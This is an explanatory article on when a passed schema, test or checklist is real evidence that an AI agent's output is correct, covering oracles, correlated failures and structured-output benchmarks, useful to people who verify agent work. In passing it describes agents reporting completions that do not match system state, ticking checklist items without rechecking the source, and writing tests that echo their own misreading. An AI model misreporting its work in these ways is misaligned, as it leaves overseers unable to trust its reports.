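# Schemas, tests and checklists as verification of AI agent outputs: when a passed check is evidence of correctness

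## What schemas, tests and checklists check

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools to do things such as run commands or edit files, and reports when it is done. Software around the model feeds it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. "The agent" usually means the model and this software together. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists four common kinds: coding agents, research agents, conversational agents for work such as customer support, and computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

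A coding agent returns a changed program, often with tests, and a research agent returns a report with sources. Other agents return records (structured data, such as a row in a payments database) or make a change in another system. An agent's report of such a change may not match the actual state of the system. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database.

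Someone has to decide whether to accept an agent's work, often without being able to read all of it. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with the code agents produce, so people must examine evidence about the code instead. Very often that evidence is a passed check, such as a record fitting a schema, a program passing its tests or a report satisfying a checklist. A passed check's *warrant* is the reason it gives for believing that the output is correct. Warrant can be large, small or zero, depending on how often the check passes wrong outputs compared with right ones.

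### One job with two errors

Suppose an agent receives an invoice with three lines, of 120, 80 and 45 euros, and a printed total of 245 euros. It has to enter the invoice in a payment record, write a function that charges a 2% late fee when payment comes more than 30 days late, and then tick a checklist to confirm that it has done the job properly.

The agent makes two mistakes. It enters the total in the record as 254 instead of 245, and its function charges the fee from day 30, although the rule charges it only from day 31. Someone who pays 245 euros exactly 30 days late owes nothing extra, but the function adds 4.90 euros.

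Even with both errors, the record can satisfy its schema, the function can pass its tests, and every item on the checklist can be ticked.

### How each check reaches its verdict

A machine cannot settle "is this correct?" as it stands. Each kind of check puts a narrower question in its place.

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values a record must have. For the payment record it might require a total that is a number above zero, a currency from a fixed list and a due date in a set format. A program called a validator compares the record with this description and returns a yes or a no. JSON Schema is a language for writing such descriptions for data in JSON, a common text format of named values. Its documentation is frank about the limits. According to JSON Schema's *What is a schema?*, a schema makes it easy to describe the surface structure of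 data, but because it cannot contain arbitrary code, it cannot express certain relationships between one piece of data and another. The documentation therefore expects a validation tool for any sufficiently complex format to have a second phase, at the level of meaning, and expects programmers to write that phase in a general-purpose language. (Some systems enforce the schema while the model is writing, by letting it choose only pieces of text that keep the output valid; the name for this is constrained decoding.)

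A *test* runs the program and compares what happens with what should happen. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, divides a unit test, which exercises a small piece of code such as a single function, into two parts. The prefix sets up the inputs and makes the call, and the oracle holds the expected behaviour. In a test of the late-fee function, the prefix might call it with 245 euros and 45 days, and the oracle would check that it returns 4.90 euros. A suite is a collection of tests, and a program passes the suite when it passes every test. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent a problem report from a real software project and counts its solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before.

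A *checklist* is a fixed list of conditions that someone or something marks. Code can decide some items, such as whether a due date is present. Others need judgement from a person, the agent itself, or a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion. How much a tick shows depends on what the marker did before ticking. In a worked example from Anthropic's developer documentation, one agent drafts a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, with word-for-word quotations. A separate grader then opens every cited address, searches the page for the quoted words, checks that they support the claim, and scores the brief's coverage against a seven-item list. The grader catches the first agent citing a press release where the task called for a 10-K, the annual report that US companies file with their regulator. The invoice agent, by contrast,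 may tick "total matches invoice" without opening the invoice again. A reader who sees only the finished checklist cannot tell whether the marker went back to the source.

A *format-level check* is a check on the form of an output, or on a fixed list of conditions, that a wrong output can satisfy. Schema validation is one example, and so is a checklist whose items a marker can tick without going back to the evidence. Tests go further because they run the program, but they too compare its behavior only with the expectations someone wrote into them.

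### Four claims a pass might support

People use "correct" for several different things, and a pass on one of them is easily taken for a pass on all. Four claims need separating:

1. The output has the right form.
2. It agrees with itself.
3. It meets the written specification.
4. It is true, or it does what the user wanted.

People who manage data have long distinguished validity from accuracy. *Meet the data quality dimensions*, UK government guidance from 2021, defines validity as conformity to the expected format, type and range, and accuracy as data reflecting reality. In its example of a system that stores eye colour, "pale" is an invalid entry, while "blue" is valid but inaccurate if the person's eyes are brown. The 254 in the payment record is also valid but inaccurate.

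The same guidance defines consistency as values not conflicting with one another, within a record or across data sets. A postcode, for example, should fit the locality in the address. If the payment record keeps the three invoice lines next to the total, adding them up exposes the 254 as an error. But if the agent had also misread the last line as 54, the lines would add up to 120 + 80 + 54 = 254, and the record would be consistent but wrong in two places. A program and its tests can share an error in the same way. Sion and April describe an agent that reads a specification, interprets it, and derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and tests match each other but not the specification.

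The written specification is the standard for the third claim, and the fourth goes beyond it. NASA's engineering handbook calls the first kind of work verification and the second validation. Verification supplies objective evidence that the product met every "shall" statement in the requirements document. Validation compares the product with what its customers and users expect of it, in the environment where they will use it. Sion and April put the relation in two short formulas. Let R be what the stakeholders require, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment and P the program. A correct development then needs both

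P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R,

where ⊨ can be read as "guarantees". The program must satisfy the specification, and the specification, together with the assumptions, must secure what people required. Checking the program against the specification bears only on the first formula. The late-fee function fails there, since the rule reads "more than 30 days". But repairing it would leave the second formula open. If the contract behind the rule sets the fee at 1.5%, a function that charges exactly 2% from day 31 meets its specification and overcharges everyone who pays late. The record has the same problem one step back: an agent that copies 245 faithfully has done as instructed, and if the supplier billed for goods that never arrived, 245 is still not the amount owed.

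A later one of the four claims can be true of an output even when an earlier one is false. A date can be correct but fail a check on its format. An output can also break the written standard yet serve the user better. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline policy, which gave the simulated customer a better result than the one the benchmark's designers had in mind. So a failed check is not conclusive either, at least about the fourth claim.

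### The oracle problem

Checking form and self-agreement takes only a description of the format and some arithmetic. For the other two claims, the check must be given an expected result or a way to recognise one. Software testers call whatever supplies this an *oracle*, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, and they call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey, notes that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically but had paid far less attention to how a tester knows what the right output would be.

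Barr and colleagues define a test oracle D as a function that takes a sequence of things done to a system and responses observed from it, and returns true (acceptable) or false. The function is partial, meaning that for some behaviour it returns no verdict at all. They compare it with the *ground truth* G, an imaginary oracle that covers every case and always gives the right answer. For any behaviour a:

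- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever it accepts is in fact right.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is right.

An oracle generally cannot be both sound and complete, and the ground truth is unknown in all but the most trivial cases. But one can estimate how often a real check errs in each direction. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that pass, which is zero for a sound oracle. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that fail, which is zero for a complete one. For example, an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, found that some tests looked for a script at a file path the task description never mentioned, so an agent could do the work and still fail.

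Sometimes there is no expected result to compare an output with. Elaine Weyuker wrote in 1982 about "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer that nobody has yet. A research agent's market forecast often has the same problem, but a late-fee function can be tested because a clerk can work out the fee by hand.

Barr and colleagues sort 694 publications, from 1978 to 2012, by where the expected result comes from. In the largest group, 317 publications, it comes from a formal specification. In another 245, it comes from an earlier version of the program, an independently written second version, or a relation that must hold between several runs. For example, one can test a program for eˣ without knowing any of its values, because eᵃ times e⁻ᵃ must equal 1. A further 76 rely on implicit knowledge that holds for nearly all programs, such as that a crash is a fault. Checking for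 crashes takes little effort but misses most errors that don't cause one, such as charging a fee a day early. The remaining 56 deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle, so a person must judge the output. People are expensive oracles, but they are valuable because they may know informal expectations and customs of the field that nobody has written down.

Agents make the problem harder in two ways. First, many of their tasks have more than one good answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can produce different, equally acceptable responses, and what counts as acceptable may depend on whether the reader is a product manager or a technical lead. A check that compares outputs with a single reference answer therefore rejects good work if it is strict and accepts bad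 work if it is loose.

The second problem, probably the more serious for anyone deciding whether to accept an output, is that the agent can now supply the oracle itself. Established test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop already do this crudely. They run a program, record what it does, and write tests asserting that it should keep doing so. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that such tests assume the current code is correct. They can detect later changes but not an error that is already there. The same paper cites work by Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that tests written by language models also tend to capture what the program does instead of what somebody intended. Compiling and running a test doesn't reveal this problem, because it shows only that the test builds and runs. Chu and colleagues still list the correctness of the oracle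 among the open challenges.

This is why it matters who wrote a test and what they could see when they wrote it. A *self-written test* comes from the agent that produced the code under test, or from the same model. A *hidden test* is one the agent can't see or change. A self-written test may be a *circular check*, one whose standard of correctness comes from the output being checked or from the misunderstanding that produced it.

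Circularity does not always do harm, and a set of small experiments by Zietsman (2026) suggests when it does. Zietsman planted one bug in each of five short functions and had Claude review each function five times, with no specification to compare against. When the bugs were textbook slips, such as a loop ending too early, the reviewer found every one in every run, because it had already learned the standard in training. Zietsman also tested functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. One of them interpolated interest rates linearly, whereas the bond market's convention is to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. All five reviews missed this, complained about something else and declared the code correct. A scenario written beforehand, which stated the expected behaviour, caught the bug at once. The comparison favours the scenarios, since whoever wrote them knew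 where the bugs were, and five functions are too few to show much about how often reviewers fail in practice. In the first run of the trade-convention experiment, comments in the code had stated the conventions. Zietsman had to remove them and start again, because the reviewer was using the comments as an oracle, comparing the code with them.

The late fee is the same kind of case as the interest rates. A reviewer who has never seen the rule can't tell whether the code should charge from day 30 or day 31. The reviewer needs to read the wording "more than 30 days" in the rule itself, because an agent that misread the rule may repeat the mistake in its summary. A check that gets its standard this way can be an *independent check*, meaning that whatever made the output wrong doesn't also make the check more likely to pass it.

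## How much a passed check should raise confidence

How far a pass should move someone depends on two numbers: how often the check passes correct outputs, and how often it passes wrong ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them most simply when one writes the probability as odds. An output with a 70% chance of being correct has odds of 7 to 3. The rule is

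odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass given correct) / P(pass given wrong).

The numerator of the fraction is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and the denominator is the false acceptance rate. When the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that the output is correct, however demanding the check looks.

If the agent derives both the late-fee function and its test from one reading of the rule, the two match whether that reading is right or wrong, so a pass is no evidence about whether the agent misread the rule. The same test may still catch a typing slip, such as a fee of 0.2 where the rule says 0.02. The fraction of errors that pass therefore differs by kind of error, and a single figure for a check depends on which errors occur and how often.

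### One check, then two

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are correct, and a check passes every correct output and 30% of the wrong ones. The check passes 700 + 90 = 790 outputs, of which 700, or 89%, are correct. The odds rule gives the same answer, since 7/3 × 1/0.3 is about 7.8 to 1.

The share of outputs that were correct before the check matters as much as the check itself. If only 20% had been correct, a pass on this same check would raise confidence to 45%. A lenient check that passes 95% of wrong outputs would raise confidence only from the original 70% to 71%. A strict check that passes 20% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones would reject most correct work, but from the same 70% starting point, an output that passed would be 98% likely to be correct.

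A second check with the same rates as the first raises confidence only if it catches some of the errors that the first one missed. If the two checks' misses are independent, the second passes 30% of the 90 wrong outputs that got through the first, leaving 27, and confidence rises from 89% to 96%. If the second check misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, all 90 get through again and confidence stays at 89%. Most pairs of checks fall between these two cases, and the correlation between their misses, ρ, measures where they fall.

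To derive the formula, consider only the wrong outputs. Let X be 1 when the first check misses the error and 0 when it catches it, and define Y in the same way for the second check. Each has average m, the miss rate, and variance m(1 − m). The average of X times Y is the joint miss rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that both checks pass, so the covariance of X and Y is the joint miss rate minus m². Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, whose product here is m(1 − m). Rearranging gives

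joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, a little more than double the 0.09 for independent checks.

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Joint miss rate | Wrong outputs left, of 300 | Confidence after both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 (misses never overlap) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 (independent) | 0.09 | 27 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 58.5 | 92% |
| 1 (same misses) | 0.3 | 90 | 89% |

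The top row is worth noticing. Two mediocre checks that are blind to different things can do better together than two independent ones.

Correlation also raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the checks get better. Two checks that each miss 1% of errors would both miss 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. At ρ = 0.5 they both miss about 1 in 200, about 50 times as many. Multiplying two small miss rates can therefore give a joint rate that is far too low, even when each rate is accurate.

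Checks can be correlated even when the people or programs doing them have no contact, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the wrong outputs contain an easy error, which any check misses 10% of the time, and half contain a hard one, which any check misses 50% of the time. Each check still misses 30% overall. But two checks both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of all errors, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.19. In the extreme case, no available check can detect some errors. If one wrong output in ten has such an error, 30 wrong outputs pass however many checks are added, and confidence never exceeds 96%.

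(All these figures are for an agent that submits each output once. An agent that retries until something passes gives wrong outputs more chances to get through.)

### Programs that failed together

Engineers relied on independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate people write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used a variant with two programs and no vote. The system continuously compared their outputs and disconnected, after a preset delay, if they differed by more than a set threshold. Some advocates also thought that having multiple versions could reduce the work of testing. Testers would run two versions on a huge number of inputs and treat the output as correct wherever they agreed, so each version would serve as the other's oracle and nobody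 would have to work out the expected answers.

Multi-version programming assumed that programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work. The program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate fifteen conditions (many of them geometrical) and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student got fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set of 200, because a shared set might have filtered out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a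 million random inputs and compared all 241 results per input with those of a "gold" program, which had already been run on several million cases in an earlier project.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. Given each program's failure rate, two or more should have failed together on 127 of the million inputs if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

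In Knight and Leveson's tables, the program labeled version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936 inputs, less than 0.1% of the total. If it were used to check version 8, from Virginia, it would itself be wrong on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed. Had the two programs failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. A checker's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its miss rate, which depends only on cases where the work being checked is wrong.

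About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults. They suggested instead that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that compilers and tests remove the idiosyncratic faults and leave typical human misconceptions. If the second suggestion is right, it is a problem for anyone who relies on tested work, because a second checker is also likely to make the errors that remain.

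The experiment drew sharp criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. Knight and Leveson responded nearly five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics had cited a UCLA study that produced six versions with hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults in the code but never tested whether the failures coincided, and that quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics also charged that the students in the experiment had followed no rigorous development process. Knight and Leveson answered that the students' programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion as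 theirs with 20 programs from four universities.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make *similar* errors. This is a fair point, and it matters more for checking outputs than it did for aircraft, because two programs that are wrong in different ways disagree, and the disagreement is a warning. But Knight and Leveson reported that voting separately on each of the 241 results changed nothing. Each result is either true or false, so a majority that is wrong on one of them has agreed on the same wrong answer. Grouping the 241 results together therefore does not fully explain the shared failures.

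They also remarked that if programmers commonly make certain errors, the people who construct the test data probably make them too. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together.

A second opinion is still useful. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a single version of the program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority of three failed on 0.004%. That is a large improvement, though if the versions had failed independently, the second figure would have been about 0.0001%.

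Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment on the original specification with AI agents instead of students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case entry test, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common cause was a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that runs through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, a correlation of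 1.

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419 times, because two correct programs can outvote a third that makes a mistake alone. Voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the programs share.

Both experiments used one specification for one small program, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. Shape of Code also notes that people often suspect the shared specification as a source of common mistakes, but reports no known published study of it. Until there is one, assuming independence by default would be risky. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and that the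 informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Circular support in philosophy

Philosophers have mostly studied the extreme case, in which the confirmation depends entirely on the thing in doubt. The best-known example is in section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where someone unsure when a train leaves checks the remembered time by picturing a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that justification means appealing to something independent, and that the mental image cannot confirm the memory if the image itself cannot be tested. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

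Once the first copy carries the story, the second will carry it whether the story is true or false, so the fraction in the odds rule is 1. The second copy would still expose a smudged figure in the first. Similarly, running a check again can reveal a random glitch, but not a mistake in the standard that both runs use.

Crispin Wright's work on the transmission of warrant covers less obvious cases. His "warrant" is roughly justification, which is close to the warrant of a passed check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) describes his example of Jessica and Jocelyn, twins whom nobody can tell apart. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid but gives you no new reason to think she isn't Jocelyn, because her looks supported "this is Jessica" only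 if you already had some reason to rule Jocelyn out. More generally, when evidence supports a claim only with the help of background information, and the claim entails part of that information, inferring that part from the claim adds no support for it. A passport in Jessica's name would be different, since it can support the claim without any prior reason to exclude her twin.

When an agent writes its own test for a late-fee function, a pass supports the claim that the function is right only if there is already reason to believe the agent read the contract's late-fee rule correctly. The pass therefore can't show that the agent read the rule correctly, so someone has to check that against the contract.

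Jonathan Vogel gave an example in 2000 of a gauge that seems to confirm its own reliability, and Titelbaum goes through it step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. When it reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full, then notes that the gauge matched the tank on this occasion. After many days she has a perfect record of matches, from which she infers that the gauge is reliable. Something has clearly gone wrong, since she never looked in the tank. Vogel aimed the case at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process formed it. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before one has any justification for thinking the source reliable.

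Titelbaum's diagnosis, that Roxanne's procedure is a no-lose investigation, is the most useful one for people who build checks. She starts without justification for believing the gauge is reliable, and she knows in advance that nothing she does will count against its reliability. She also knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up with justification for saying so. Titelbaum holds that an investigation that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man, orders him to tell convincing tales of conquest whether or not they are true, and then listens to the tales. When an agent is told to finish its report with every checklist item ticked, the ticks are evidence of about the same quality as the jester's tales.

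Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is always worthless. James Pryor holds that experience can justify a belief without any prior case for trusting the senses. On his view, even G. E. Moore's proof, "here is a hand, so there is a material world", passes justification on to its conclusion, though it cannot persuade anyone who already doubts that conclusion. Wright later described cases that fit his own condition yet seem to strengthen the conclusion a little. Markie's *Easy knowledge* (2005) offers solutions to Cohen's problem that let basic knowledge, together with knowledge of one's own beliefs, still provide inductive support. In *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, Fumerton (2025) asks why a legitimate method should not certify its own legitimacy, and finds a satisfying answer only where the certification adds nothing to the assurance the method already gave.

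The strict view risks leading to scepticism. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, starts from the idea that we cannot trust perception without first having reason to think it reliable. But it is hard to see how anyone could get that reason without using perception. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory that rules out Roxanne's reasoning is open to scepticism for a similar reason.

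This dilemma is serious for perception as a whole, because we can't check perception without relying on it. It is much less serious for an agent's output, which can be checked against other evidence. Roxanne could have used a dipstick, and a person with a payment record can usually get the invoice. Even Pryor's more generous view helps little here, because he concedes that the proof cannot persuade a doubter, and someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work is in the doubter's position.

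### Three questions to ask of a check

**Where did the check's expected answer come from?** It helps to trace the answer back to see whether its source is something the agent did not produce. A total of 245 euros that a clerk read off the invoice is independent of the agent. If the checker instead took the total from the agent's own summary, a match shows only that the agent's output is consistent with itself. Knight and Leveson's gold program was developed separately from the students' programs, but they still acknowledged that all 28 programs might share an undetected fault.

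A passed check should raise confidence less if the cause of an error in the output, such as a misreading, a gap in knowledge or a faulty document, could also have affected the check. Having different people write the two does not rule this out, as the experiment with students on opposite sides of the United States showed. Using a different model for the check may lower the correlation between errors, but Zietsman points out that this does not supply an outside standard, so two different models that compare code only with itself can still share a blind spot.

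For a passed check to raise confidence, the check should be able to reject an output with the error one is worried about. Suppose a late fee should start on day 31, but the function might start it a day early. A test at 45 days that expects a fee of 4.90 euros would pass either way, while a test at 30 days that expects no fee would catch the error.

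## Schema validation: valid records with wrong values

The payment record with a total of 254 instead of 245 passes its schema, because nothing in a schema refers to the invoice itself. Written in JSON Schema, the rules for the record might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier_id":  {"type": "string"},
    "invoice_date": {"type": "string",
                     "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
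    "due_date":     {"type": "string",
                     "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "currency":     {"enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"]},
    "lines":        {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "number"}},
    "total":        {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["supplier_id", "invoice_date", "due_date",
               "currency", "lines", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
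}
```

The schema requires six fields and allows no others. The total must be a number above zero, and the currency must be one of three listed values. The date pattern matches four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, so it accepts 2026-06-03 and also 2026-13-45, which is not a date.

### How a generator enforces a schema

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is still writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short string of characters, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it knows. JSON Schema (2025) published an account of the method by .txt, a company that sells software for it. The steps are roughly these:

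1. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that covers every text the schema permits.
2. The model computes its probabilities for the next token.
3. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid record, given everything written so far, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is called masking.
4. It scales the remaining probabilities up so that they add to 1, picks a token, and returns to step 2 until the record is complete.

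Scaling divides the probability of each permitted token by Z, the total probability of all permitted tokens at that step. Suppose the correct total is 245, and the model has just written the field name "total". It assigns 60% to 254, 20% to 245, 15% to a quotation mark and 5% to null, the JSON word for an empty value. (Real models often split a number into several tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark and the null. Z is 0.8, and the new probabilities are 75% for 254 and 25% for 245. Both have risen by the same factor, so the wrong total is still three times as likely as the correct one.

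If the generator enforces the whole schema and finishes the record, the record is certain to pass validation whether or not its values are correct. The two probabilities in the odds rule are then equal, so validating the record afterwards gives no evidence that its values are correct.

Many products enforce only part of a schema. Some rules, such as "every item in this list must be different" or "if this field is present, that one must be too", depend on what the model has already written, so enforcing them means keeping track of earlier values at every step. In late 2025, the company .txt was still working on several such rules and believed that nobody else supported them during generation. A validator that runs afterwards can still catch violations of the rules that the generator ignored.

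### Benchmarks that score form and values separately

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared the resulting records with reference answers. The researchers work for the vendor of one of the 21, the extraction model Interfaze. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 documents converted to text and 115 meeting transcripts.

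Four of the benchmark's seven metrics measure structure: whether the output fits the schema, how many of the expected fields are present, how closely the whole set of fields matches, and whether values have the right type. Two score the values, one by exact match and one with partial credit for shared words. The seventh counts a record only if all of it is exactly right.

On the Wikipedia passages, most models scored above 95% on structure, but exact-match accuracy for values ranged from 69% to 83%. The best model's value accuracy was 67% on documents and only 24% on meetings. In one meeting about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", a model recorded "25 to 35", which is a valid text value and would pass schema validation.

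These results allow an estimate of how much a passed schema check was worth. A record that is exactly right also fits the schema, so dividing the share of exactly right records by the share that fit gives the chance that a passing record is right. For the Wikipedia passages:

| Model | Fits the schema | Exactly right, all records | Exactly right, passing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
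| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 37.6% | 43.8% |

For GPT-5.4 a pass changed almost nothing. It was worth something for GPT-OSS-20B, because that model often got the form wrong.

The shares of exactly right records are probably too low. Exact matching marks "First of December" wrong where the reference has "December 1st", and one sample schema has a free-text reasoning field, which two correct answers would rarely word identically. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. None of this affects the comparison between all records and passing records for GPT-5.4, because nearly every record passed.

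*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) found that models produced valid output much less often on harder material. It tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Only 107 of 210 attempts produced valid output, and none did for the 369-field schema, which covered company financial filings. The models got 4.6% of fields right when every field of an invalid output was counted as wrong, and 72.9% when only valid outputs were counted.

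That jump doesn't measure the value of a passed check, because an invalid output may contain plenty of correct values and the valid ones came mostly from the easier schemas. Even within one domain, sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, partly because the scoring treated a long list of athletes as one field and marked it down for differences in structure.

Newer models do better, but the gap remains. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work for LlamaIndex, tested 18 systems, including an extraction service that LlamaIndex sells, on 100 artificial documents designed to be difficult. Their benchmark, *ExtractBench Pro*, builds on a different ExtractBench from the one by Ferguson and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 processed 61 documents without error, the most of any system, and its average score for individual values was 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on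 individual values, at 96.3%, but got only 59 documents entirely right. Many extractors now score above 95% on older benchmarks, so these figures are a guide to performance on hard documents rather than ordinary invoices.

The reference answers can be wrong too. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) noticed that many apparent model errors were errors in the benchmark. Every public dataset they examined, including sets of lease contracts, financial news and personal data, had incorrect or inconsistent reference answers. They give examples but no error rates, and their company, Cleanlab, sells software for finding such mistakes. On their corrected set of personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of records entirely right. The second figure is more relevant to someone who has to accept whole records.

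When a model helps correct a benchmark's reference answers, those answers are a weaker test of that model. Goh and Mueller used leading models in their error analysis. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review their reference answers, and the same model then came first on the meeting transcripts, though this may be a coincidence because people reviewed those transcripts one by one. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by generating each document and its answers from the same underlying data.

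### Whether enforcing a schema lowers accuracy

There is a long-running dispute over whether enforcing a schema makes the values worse, rather than just failing to improve them. In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and .txt replied that the comparison was unfair.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend the method with a short proof. Let P(Y) be the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y without a mask. Masking divides the probability of each token in Y by the Z for that step, so for an answer of T tokens

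P(Y with the mask) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Z is never larger than 1, so constrained decoding can't lower the probability of the correct answer. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. In experiments with ten open models on arithmetic, letter puzzles and competition mathematics, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same.

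*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also attributes most of the accuracy loss to asking for a format rather than enforcing it. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when its provider enforced formats other than JSON. Letting a model reason in ordinary language before formatting its answer recovered most of the loss.

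The best evidence that enforcing a schema can reduce accuracy comes from very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the format was only described in the prompt or enforced with a schema, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Enforcement made another small model more accurate on a different set of tasks, so model size alone doesn't determine whether it helps or harms accuracy.

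The proof may be consistent with accuracy falling by almost half, because it treats the correct answer as a single string of tokens. A correct record can have its fields in several orders and its spaces in different places, so a grammar that permits only one version may exclude the one the model would have got right. Ray's results show which field went wrong but don't establish this cause.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, show errors moving from form to values. They tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 short messages such as support tickets and sick-leave requests. The table compares describing the schema in the prompt with describing it and also enforcing it, added up over the models:

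| | Schema in the prompt | Also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed outright | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
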